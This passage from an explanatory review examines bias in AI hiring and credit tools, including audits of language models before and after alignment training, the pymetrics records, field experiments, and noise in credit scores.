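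*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), from researchers at the French company Malt, reports minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but the same skills and experience carried different weight for candidates from different groups. If experience helps one group more and a degree helps another more, the groups' averages can be similar while candidates with particular backgrounds are still at a disadvantage.

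These audits all concern jobs. On credit, Gao and colleagues cite Fuster and colleagues (2022), who found that machine-learning models can predict more accurately while widening disparities between racial groups, because some groups benefit more than others from better prediction. A matched-application test might not detect this, because a model blind to race would pass even if the other features it uses put one group at a disadvantage. The test is better suited to a language model that reads the whole application, including the applicant's name.

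### Alignment training as a policy against discrimination

A developer that trains a model not to discriminate is in a similar position to the employer in the opening example, which adopted a rule and assumed it would work. Wang and colleagues audited 29 models, of which 20 had undergone alignment training and nine had only been pre-trained. They could examine the effect of alignment more closely in ten matched pairs, each comparing the same model before and after the training.

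They built candidates for 177 occupations, which together account for nearly half of US employment, using official data on the skills, education and experience each occupation requires. A short section in every résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability. Each model saw 70,800 pairs of candidates and picked one from each pair. The two candidates differed in both qualifications and group, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how much weight each characteristic carried:

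log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = group effects + qualification effects + effect of the order shown.

For the aligned models, the effect of being female was 0.119 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^0.119 = 1.13, a woman won 13 per cent more often than an otherwise identical man, or about 53 contests to 47. Black candidates won 8 per cent more often than White ones, or about 52 contests to 48. Disabled candidates won 6 per cent less often than non-disabled ones, or about 48 contests to 52.

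Wang and colleagues estimated that the advantage for women was about equal to that of an additional year of education. All 20 aligned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied more. Some models favoured disabled candidates, but the average effect was a statistically clear penalty.

Alignment training enlarged all three effects in the ten matched pairs. The advantage for women rose by 396 per cent and the advantage for Black candidates by 413 per cent, making both about five times as large. The disability penalty grew by 152 per cent, to about two and a half times its original size.

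The models barely responded to qualifications before alignment. Pseudo-R², a statistic that is 0 when the characteristics do nothing to predict a model's choices, was approximately zero for the pre-trained models and 0.29 for the aligned ones. Because the pre-trained models were choosing almost at random, their small group effects are poor evidence that they were fair, for the reason Webster gives.

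Alignment training also increased the weight the models gave to every qualification, by between 235 and 352 per cent. As one way to allow for this, the last two columns below divide each group effect by the weight the same models gave to a year of education, using the published coefficients for the matched pairs.

| Comparison | Before alignment | After alignment | In years of education, before | In years of education, after |
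|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black against White | 1.9% more often | 10.1% more often | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 3.4% less often | 8.3% less often | 1.6 | 0.9 |

(The percentages after alignment differ slightly from 13, 8 and 6 because they cover only the models in matched pairs.)

Measured this way, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the disability penalty shrank by almost half. Measured against grades, skills or work experience instead, the two advantages grew by up to about half, and the disability penalty still shrank. Much of the apparent amplification may therefore be a side effect of turning a model that chose almost at random into one that uses the information it is given. But applicants face the aligned model, and a disabled applicant loses more contests after alignment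 than before, however much better the model has become at assessing degrees.

The comparison also covers all the training between the two versions of a model, including training to follow instructions. It shows that this training as a whole enlarged the effects, but not that the lessons about discrimination did.

### A second comparison of models before and after alignment

Bone and colleagues made a similar comparison and reached a partly different result. Alignment training made their ten models 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more favourable to Black and female candidates, but much of that change came from a few unusual models. Two of them, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4, had penalised Black candidates by about 7 points before alignment and were nearly neutral afterwards. Without those two, the change for race was almost zero.

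The two audits may differ because Bone and colleagues used names, while Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race and gender outright. An explicit statement is harder to miss, and a model may be more likely to connect it with what it learned in training about fair treatment. Real résumés contain names more often than such statements, so Bone and colleagues' smaller changes are a better guide to ordinary use in that respect.

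The results for age were more consistent. Alignment reduced the models' likelihood of choosing candidates over 45, relative to candidates under 35, by 3.6 points, and the penalty for older candidates grew in eight of the ten models. In one family of models whose intermediate versions are public, the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The same stage most improved the selection of candidates by their qualifications. Here too, the share of variation in choices explained by group characteristics barely changed, from 1.5 per cent before alignment to 1.6 per cent after, while the share explained by qualifications rose from 9.3 to 16.5 per cent.

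Agreement between models creates a further problem. At least nine of the ten models rejected the same candidate in 5.6 per cent of cases before alignment and 17.3 per cent afterwards. The rate after alignment was 20.1 per cent for older candidates and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. Most of the rise came from models agreeing about qualifications, which an employer would welcome. But human employers in the 2022 experiment differed greatly in their biases, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could try another. Trying other firms helps less if they use models with the same bias.

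### Comparisons with human employers

Wang and colleagues compared the aligned models with a meta-analysis of 169 matched-application tests on employers in several countries.

| Group | Positive replies from human employers | Selection by aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

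(The models' figure for race is 9 per cent here and 8 per cent above because the researchers averaged the models in a different way.)

On these figures, replacing a typical human screener with a model would reverse the disadvantage for Black applicants and remove most of the disadvantage for disabled ones. The size of the human bias depends heavily on which study is used as the benchmark. Among the large US firms in the 2022 experiment, Black applicants received only about 9 per cent fewer contacts than white applicants.

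The two kinds of test also involve different decisions. Employers could reply to as many applicants as they liked, but the models had to pick one of two. A model forced to choose between closely matched candidates may show a slight preference that would not matter if it could accept both. The direction of each result in the table is therefore more reliable than the differences in size.

The models resembled people in how they used the information. For the same general skills, they gave more credit to candidates from all three disadvantaged groups, as a human recruiter might if they assumed these candidates had faced more obstacles. But when a résumé listed no work experience, the female advantage fell from about 15 to 10 per cent, and the disability penalty rose from about 7 to 11 per cent. A recent graduate with a disability might therefore face a larger penalty than the average suggests.

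### Why disability fares differently

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the alignment data of Olmo 3, the only family in their audit whose training data are fully public. Disability appeared in 4.6 per cent of the 110,295 examples they examined that were meant to teach safe behaviour, gender in 5.8 per cent and race in 5.1 per cent. The difference was larger among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 22 per cent less often than gender and 33 per cent less often than race. Among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, the gaps were 34 and 40 per cent.

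They also measured how far changing a candidate's description from non-disabled to disabled moved the models' internal calculations towards choosing that candidate. After alignment, the final step of the calculation had shifted in favour of women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled ones.

This evidence makes a shortage of examples a plausible cause but does not establish it, because the researchers did not add examples about disability and retrain a model to see whether the penalty disappeared. A simpler possibility is that a model may have learned to treat a disability as affecting how well someone can do certain jobs, which would be harder to correct than an arbitrary preference between names. If the shortage is responsible, a developer can introduce a disparity by leaving examples out of its training against discrimination, and every employer that uses the model will inherit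 it.

### Passing explicit tests while keeping the association

Alignment training can also change what a model says about groups more than it changes the associations behind its decisions. ChatGPT's refusal to tell racist jokes in 2022 was an early example. Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. As Keita and colleagues summarise it, models that passed explicit tests of bias still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates. People's survey answers similarly differ from how they treat applicants.

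Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found something similar with dialect. In their tests, models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. According to Keita and colleagues, instructions to be fair hid the bias without removing it. The models in that study are now old. But in the 2026 test of 19 models as text annotators, described earlier, models again gave lower ratings to writers of African American English, so newer training has not eliminated the problem.

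The results on dialect and on names can both be right. Developers know that researchers test models with names such as Emily and Lakisha, and alignment training teaches models about race as an explicit topic, but dialect conveys race implicitly. A model that slightly favours Black-sounding names could still mark down a cover letter written in African American English, and an audit based on names would not detect this bias.

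### Instructions that stop working in realistic settings

An employer usually cannot retrain a language model, but it can add a sentence to the model's instructions telling it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions in hiring. Keita and colleagues report that simple instructions failed once the tests included realistic context, and that the resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

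Whether a gap of 12 percentage points fails the four-fifths rule depends on how many people get interviews. Interview rates of 72 and 60 per cent give an impact ratio of 0.83, which passes, while rates of 32 and 20 per cent give 0.63, which fails. An employer that tested its instruction on a few bare résumés could see no gap, then find one after adding its own job descriptions and company details.

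In the salary test, Keita and colleagues told each model to act either as an ordinary recruiter who relied on intuition under time pressure or as a senior expert who used standard frameworks and had received ethics or fairness training. Men received higher estimates in both roles, and the expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others. In the smaller experiment that separated names from wording, male names and pronouns clearly raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. The roles differ in experience and method as well as fairness training, so the test can't show which of these helped.

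### Biases that models form as they work

A model can also acquire a bias after training. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), language models played a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of an imaginary city on 40 hires. For each hire, the player picks one of four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded.

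Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this. If the first Tufa hired as a doctor does well, choosing another Tufa for the next medical job seems sensible, and that hire will probably succeed too. The player never finds out that an Aima or a Reku would have done equally well, which is a small-scale example of the selective-labels problem.

The researchers divided the jobs into four kinds, such as those of doctors and teachers or those of janitors and cashiers. Their main measure is how far each group ends up confined to particular kinds of job. It starts from entropy, a measure of spread:

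H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of a group's hires that went to each kind of job. If the hires are evenly spread, H is 2, and if they all went to one kind, H is 0. The index is 2 minus the average H, so it runs from 0 (no separation) to 2 (complete separation). Random choices score about 0.25, because small numbers never spread perfectly evenly.

People scored 0.84 in the original experiment. The latest models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, which is close to complete separation. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. A more capable model is presumably better at detecting which choices have succeeded, and in this game that leads it to settle on those choices too early.

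The content of this bias came from the game, not from the training data. The groups do not exist, so no text could have taught a model that Tufas make good doctors. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and found that which group ended up in a given kind of job varied about as much between runs as between human players. An existing association with the invented names would have produced the same pattern each time. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Its assignments were more consistent between runs, so the sound of the names or some other fixed preference may have played a part. Training may still have given the models their habit of generalising from a few cases.

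Deleting protected characteristics from the training data could not prevent such a bias, and a matched-application test that gives the model one request at a time would not detect it. The game's conditions do exaggerate the bias. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10 per cent, most models tried more groups and separated them less. In a related task about resettling refugees, giving the models each person's age and education also reduced the separation in most cases. A real employer would have such information, but would wait months to learn whether a hire had worked out.

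The researchers then tried four instructions. Asking the model to be fair, telling it that it valued equality, and saying that the city valued diversity each helped some models, but not reliably. The fourth instruction, which changed the goal, worked much better. In it, the mayor offered a bonus for variety of one extra point the first time the player hired someone from a given group for a given kind of job, half a point the second time and a third of a point the third. Nearly all the models then spread the groups more evenly than random choice would have, although Google's Gemini did not.

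The bonus does not reduce the number of successful hires in the game because the groups are identical. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it could do so where applicants from different groups differ in relevant ways, such as education. An employer would also need legal advice before rewarding a model for taking group membership into account, since that may be disparate treatment.

If an employer trained its next model on the results of such a run, the new bias would become ordinary bias in training data. The records would be hard to question, because every label would be accurate and about 90 per cent of the hires in every group would have succeeded in the jobs they were given.

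## Records from hiring tools in use

The tests above used invented applicants, and no job depended on the answers. Records from tools that employers use can show how a tool affects real applicants in each group. The reasons for any difference are harder to identify than in a matched-application test, because real applicants differ in many ways besides race and sex. Employers and vendors usually keep these records private, so few are available.

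The largest set of records comes from pymetrics, a company that built hiring models for other employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but could not veto their findings.

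### How pymetrics built its models

The models' features came from how applicants played 12 or 16 online games, not from their résumés. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model using at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from the pymetrics database as negative examples. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, about 58 per cent of applicants. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look further at anyone the model had not recommended.

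The tool therefore looked for applicants who resembled current staff. An employer could make resemblance a better measure of ability by using its best performers as the examples, but they all had to be people it had already hired. If its managers had favoured one group, and members of that group tended to play one of the games more cautiously, cautious play could become a proxy for the group.

The vendor pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before clients used it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training procedure constrained the models to avoid adverse impact.

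### Why the overall figures looked acceptable

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor had also combined all positions in an earlier analysis and found no disparity that would prompt legal scrutiny.

US guidance applies the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position where enough applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

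| Group | Recommended overall | Overall impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6 per cent) had adverse impact against Black applicants.

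To explain how the overall figures hid this, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* asks readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
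|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 210 of 300 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

A quarter of the Black applicants' applications were for the finance job, where the model recommended them half as often as White applicants. The two groups' recommendation rates are identical when the jobs are combined, but a better chance at the warehouse job doesn't help someone who wanted the finance job.

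The real figures suggest something similar. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended these at the same rate as the leading group's in each position, they would have recommended 11,513 more, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. That would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5 to about 60 per cent, slightly above the White rate. The combined figures therefore hid much of the gap. Black applicants may have done relatively well in other positions, or applied more often to positions where the models recommended most people. The published totals do not separate these explanations, and the comparison is rough because the leading group was not always White.

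The 82 positions made up 10.6 per cent of the total but received 25.9 per cent of Black applicants' applications because they were larger. They averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the others averaged fewer than 170. Larger positions were more likely to fail partly because a moderate gap among hundreds of applicants is hard to attribute to luck, while the same gap among 40 may not be statistically significant. Some of the smaller positions that passed may therefore have had the same problem.

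In the paper, the 26 per cent is a share of the applications Black applicants submitted. Two public summaries, one by Stanford HAI and the other Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, report it as a share of the applicants themselves. Of the Black applicants, 30.7 per cent applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the disparities. Among the broad occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants (across only eight positions) and 0.79 for Asian applicants (across only ten). Bommasani and colleagues warn that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers. An auditor who merged the pymetrics records this way would have found no problem.

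### Rejection by one model after another

Game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against a person at every employer that used pymetrics. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have been rejected for all four. The researchers still found more complete rejections than chance would produce after allowing for differences in how selective the positions were. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten, although that is only about 20 people.

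These people might have been applying for unsuitable jobs. To check, the researchers had pymetrics run the game results of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers sampled only from models that had assessed people with overlapping applications, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

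Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the records of the 2022 matched-application test on large US employers, and suggest that it may be a feature of relying on one vendor. The comparison supports this less than it appears to, because the 2022 applicants were fictitious and the researchers had made them about equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers with good tests would also tend to reject the same people. Distinguishing a shared mistake from a shared correct judgement requires data on job performance, which the pymetrics records don't contain.

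### What the pymetrics records leave open

Without performance data, these records also cannot show whether the games predicted good work or whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race. The researchers think this led them to undercount the harm, because their analysis left out some affected applicants and positions where too few people reported their race. The people who answered may also differ from those who did not. Applications came from many countries, especially India and the United Kingdom, so a gap between Asian and White applicants may partly reflect differences between countries.

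The records do not show that choosing employees as positive examples caused the disparities. One of the researchers, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University that "we don't know what is causing these disparities". Biased examples are one plausible explanation. Another is that the vendor balanced its models on one set of people and then used them on applicants who played differently. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vendor's current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

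The models also date from 2022 or earlier, and some newer tools behave differently. A pymetrics model always gave the same score to the same game results. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on separate attempts. This makes bias harder to detect, because a gap between the scores of two matched CVs might disappear when an auditor submits them again.

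The records don't compare the hiring tools with human screeners, which is their most important limitation for an employer choosing a screening method. Human screeners might have produced smaller or larger disparities for these positions. Finding out requires a study in which a model and human screeners judge the same applicants.

### A randomised trial of a résumé model

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports such a study at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past résumés to predict who would receive a job offer. It then scored about 40,000 new applicants and selected roughly 800 to whom the model gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. The company guaranteed interviews to a randomly chosen half of this group, while human screeners decided whether to interview the other half,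 as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

The usual process gave interviews to about 50 per cent of the applicants the model had picked. The guarantee raised this by 30 percentage points, and most of those still not interviewed had withdrawn. Any extra offers in the guaranteed half must therefore have gone to applicants the model picked but the screeners would have rejected. If each half had 400 people, the guarantee produced about 120 extra interviews. Thirty-seven per cent of these led to an offer, or about 44 offers the company would not otherwise have made.

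These applicants were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews than those whom both the model and the screeners would have chosen, and about 15 to 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, although Cowgill measured productivity by lines of code added and deleted, which is a crude measure of a programmer's value.

The benefits came mainly from applicants with unconventional backgrounds, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people with no referral or previous experience. Cowgill says the model also increased hiring of women and racial minorities. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its sections on differences between groups and on the role of noise contain only headings. Random assignment provides strong evidence that screeners overlooked good applicants, but the evidence on race and sex is weaker.

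A model can help a group even if it scores that group lower. If screeners penalise inexperience more than the model does, inexperienced applicants gain when the model replaces the screeners. An auditor who looked only at the model's weights would see a penalty for inexperience and wrongly conclude that the model hurts these applicants.

The trial also adds to the evidence on human review. Screeners agreed with the model's choice in 60 per cent of cases when they judged independently (excluding applicants who had withdrawn), and in 85 per cent when they knew its choice. Their deference probably did little harm here, because their own ratings did not improve the model's predictions of who would pass.

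### Why inconsistent screeners can help a model

The company's model treated every applicant who had not received an offer as a failure, including those the screeners had never interviewed. Rambachan and Roth showed that a model trained this way inherits the screeners' bias. Cowgill explains how such a model might still improve on the screeners' decisions if those decisions were inconsistent enough.

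Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview, one from an elite college and one from another college. The elite graduate has a 30 per cent chance of passing the interview and the other applicant has a 60 per cent chance, but the screener prefers elite graduates. The model learns from how many applicants of each kind received offers.

| How often the screener picks the other college, out of 100 | Offers to elite graduates | Offers to the others | Whom the model prefers |
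|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 27 | 6 | Elite graduates |
| 40 times | 18 | 24 | The others |

The screener is biased in both rows. In the second, mood or other irrelevant influences led the screener to make enough exceptions to tell from the records who was better. A model trained on those records would always choose the applicant from the other college, whom the screener chose less than half the time. With these pass rates, the model switches to that applicant once the screener makes the exception more than a third of the time. The bigger the difference in quality, the fewer exceptions it takes.

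This only works if the interviews are reasonably fair. If the interviewers also underrate a group badly enough, no amount of inconsistency at the first stage will correct the model. A successful model could also undermine the next one, because an algorithm that applies its preferences consistently stops producing the exceptions a later model could learn from.

### Choosing some applicants in order to learn about them

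In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a model that deliberately selects some applicants because its predictions about them are uncertain. They tested it on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company. The company rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the basis of their résumés, and 90 per cent of its interviews did not lead to a hire.

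A standard model selects the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty,

where uncertainty is greater for people whose features are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a common background, a predicted chance of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.01. Another has a rare background, a predicted chance of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The standard model prefers the first. The exploring model scores them at about 0.14 and 0.20, so it prefers the second. The result of the interview then joins the training data. If people with that background do badly, the model learns to avoid them, and if they do well, it has found applicants that the standard model would have kept missing.

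Li and colleagues trained both models on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select from applicants from 2018 and early 2019. They used each model to select as many people as the company's recruiters had.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
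| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models appeared to choose much better than the recruiters, but the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. An employer that looked only at hiring rates and women's share would conclude that the standard model was a great success and had increased diversity.

The exploring model received each applicant's race and gender, which could amount to disparate treatment. Without that information, it chose a group that was 14 per cent Black or Hispanic, still a higher share than in the recruiters' selections, and its estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. Li and colleagues also tried a standard model with quotas that matched the make-up of the applicant pool, but its estimated hiring rate was only about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers suggest that the quotas forced the model to take a fixed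 number from each group in every batch of 100 applicants, however strong that batch was.

The company did not use these models to decide whom to interview, so the hiring rates in the table are estimates. The researchers inferred them from similar applicants whom the company interviewed, which is reasonable if the recruiters saw little about applicants that was missing from the data. A second test, like the study of New York bail judges, relied on random assignment to more and less lenient screeners. Among applicants who got an interview only because their screener was lenient, the company hired about 8.5 per cent of those the exploring model scored highly and 6.3 per cent of those it scored low. This difference is in the same direction as the main result but much smaller, and the standard errors are large enough that it could be due to chance.

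The label "hired" also depends on the company's own interviewers, who may have been biased. Performance ratings were available for only 180 of the people hired. In this group, the people recruiters had been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating, while the models' scores had a weak positive relationship with top ratings. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and includes only people who had passed every stage.

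The study also could not test exploration fully. The models could learn only from the applicants they selected whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and neither model showed clear signs of learning during the 16 months. The exploring model's selection of Black and Hispanic applicants did not decline over that time. It should have declined if those applicants had done worse than the model predicted.

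### Newer field experiments

*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, reports a field experiment with AI assessment and asynchronous interviews, in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer present. The researchers followed the applicants' later careers and found that the AI assessment predicted success in employment substantially better than human recruiters did. Measuring success by later careers partly avoids the problem of judging a model by the approval of the company that trained it, although other employers' biases also affect who succeeds.

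In 2024, the economist Mallory Avery and co-authors reported field experiments in which evaluators who did not see a model's scores rated women lower than men. Showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. Their readiness to follow the model seems to have reduced their own bias, although in the résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington, people's readiness to follow recommendations spread the model's bias.

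Using AI also narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates. Survey answers suggested that some women expected a human evaluator to be biased. A vendor's records of completed applications would not show this effect, because they exclude people who gave up before finishing. Avery and co-authors calculate that using the tool would reduce gender diversity, compared with not using AI, only if the tool were substantially biased against women.

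## Records from lenders

Hiring records rarely show who would have done the job well. Lenders have a better label for their training data, which is whether the borrower defaulted. US credit-scoring models usually define default as falling at least 90 days behind on a payment within the next two years, and this does not depend on a loan officer's opinion of the borrower. Mortgage records also include applicants' race and sex, so researchers can look for discrimination in millions of real decisions.

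### What repayment records leave out

Repayment is still an imperfect label, because lenders have the usual problem of selective labels and because a credit score can affect the outcome it predicts. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* reproduces the abstract of a study of a March 2020 rule change that gave borrowers of similar risk different scores. A score one standard deviation higher cut the default rate over the following year by 76 per cent, presumably because it made credit easier to get or cheaper. Someone whose score is too low by mistake may therefore default partly because of the score, and the default will then make the score look correct.

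The features also reflect past lending decisions. A US credit score usually runs from 300 to 850 and summarises a person's credit file, which covers past payments, debts, the age and variety of their accounts, and recent applications. People build up a file by borrowing, so those whom lenders have refused have less in theirs. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) cites a federal estimate that 11 per cent of US consumers have no score. These people are disproportionately young, poor or from minority groups.

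### Bias and noise in a credit score

A credit score's errors for a group are biased if they lean in one direction, for example by understating how reliably members repay, and noisy if they are large in both directions, even when they average out to zero. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, argue that noise alone can cause a group to receive fewer loans.

They treat each score as the applicant's true creditworthiness plus a random error. A sensible lender does not take a noisy score at face value. Its best estimate of the applicant is

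(h × score + h₀ × group average) / (h + h₀),

where h is the precision of the score (1 divided by the variance of its errors) and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness in the group. When precision is low, the estimate stays close to the group's average whatever the score.

Suppose creditworthiness has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in each of two groups. The lender approves anyone it estimates at 60 or more, a standard that 16 per cent of each group truly meets. Its estimates have a typical error of 5 points in the first group and 10 in the second.

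| | Precise scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's estimate for an applicant who scores 65 | 62 | 57.5 |
| Score an applicant needs for approval | 62.5 | 70 |
| Share of the group approved | 13% | 8% |

Nobody in this example is prejudiced, and the scores are right on average. The second group loses loans because its good applicants cannot prove they are good. Noise has the opposite effect if the lender is lenient. With a cut-off of 40, the lender would approve 87 per cent of the first group and 92 per cent of the second, because bad applicants would also be harder to spot.

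Blattner and Nelson measured noise in real credit scores using TransUnion credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They inferred race from names and addresses. To address selective labels, they checked whether applicants refused a mortgage fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan. Among people who got mortgages, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.

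They judged the scores mainly by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, the AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

### Thin files and more complex models

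A more complex model can't add information that a file lacks. Two people might each have one credit card and one missed payment from three years ago. One forgot a bill while moving house, and the other was running out of money. If their files are identical, any model will give them both the same score. It can only learn what share of people with such files default.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling would narrow the gap in accuracy between minority and other mortgage applicants. They trained several kinds of model on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 features from their credit reports. They tried separate models for each group, then gave minority applicants more weight in the training data. Neither change had much effect on the gap. Features predicted default in much the same way in both groups, unlike in the Home Credit data, where work experience predicted it differently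 for men and women.

The contents of the credit files explained more of the accuracy gap. The credit score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and a lack of mortgages together accounted for 46 per cent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 per cent for low-income applicants. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for these groups because their incomes are less stable. If so, thicker files would close only part of the gap.

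Albanesi and Vamossy dispute the conclusion about models. They trained a machine-learning model on Experian credit files from a panel of a million households, using only information the law allows in a credit score, and tested its predictions on data from two years later.

| Group | AUC of the credit score | AUC of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
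| Mostly Black or Hispanic ZIP codes | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other ZIP codes | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model cut the gap between the two kinds of ZIP code from 0.062 to 0.029. It was also nearly as accurate for thin files as for thick ones, which suggests that thin files contain useful information that the credit score didn't reflect.

Both papers find that the same features matter in every group, but they differ on how much more a model can extract from existing files. Blattner and Nelson's models performed about as well as VantageScore, so there was little extra accuracy for any group to gain. Part of the difference may be that Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy included everyone with a credit file. About 8 per cent of Albanesi and Vamossy's sample was already 90 days behind on a debt. Default is easy to predict for these people, and a model that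 identified them well would improve most in groups with many of them. The advantage of Albanesi and Vamossy's model could therefore be smaller among mortgage applicants.

### What noise costs, and how it lasts

To estimate how many loans noise prevents, Blattner and Nelson needed data on applicants whom banks only just approved. They used inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks approve more people in those areas shortly before an inspection. If a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the borrowers it would otherwise have refused have a default rate of 30 per cent.

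The actual rates were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. If banks had held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers who only just qualified should have been safer than other borrowers who only just qualified. They were not, so this test showed no sign of prejudice.

The researchers simulated a lender whose scores were equally precise for everyone. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. For low-income applicants it rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also exposed bad risks. The paper's headline claim that equal precision could roughly halve approval disparities holds for minority applicants but not for low-income ones. The estimates come from refinancing loans in poorer areas, and the evidence from inspections was weaker for low-income borrowers.

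Noise can also perpetuate itself, because refused applicants' files stay thin. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner suggests that a bank could lend to some people with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology ("fintech") companies already do. The hiring model that chose some applicants to learn about them used the same idea, but here the lender bears the cost of unpaid loans.

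### Who gains when a lender replaces a simple model

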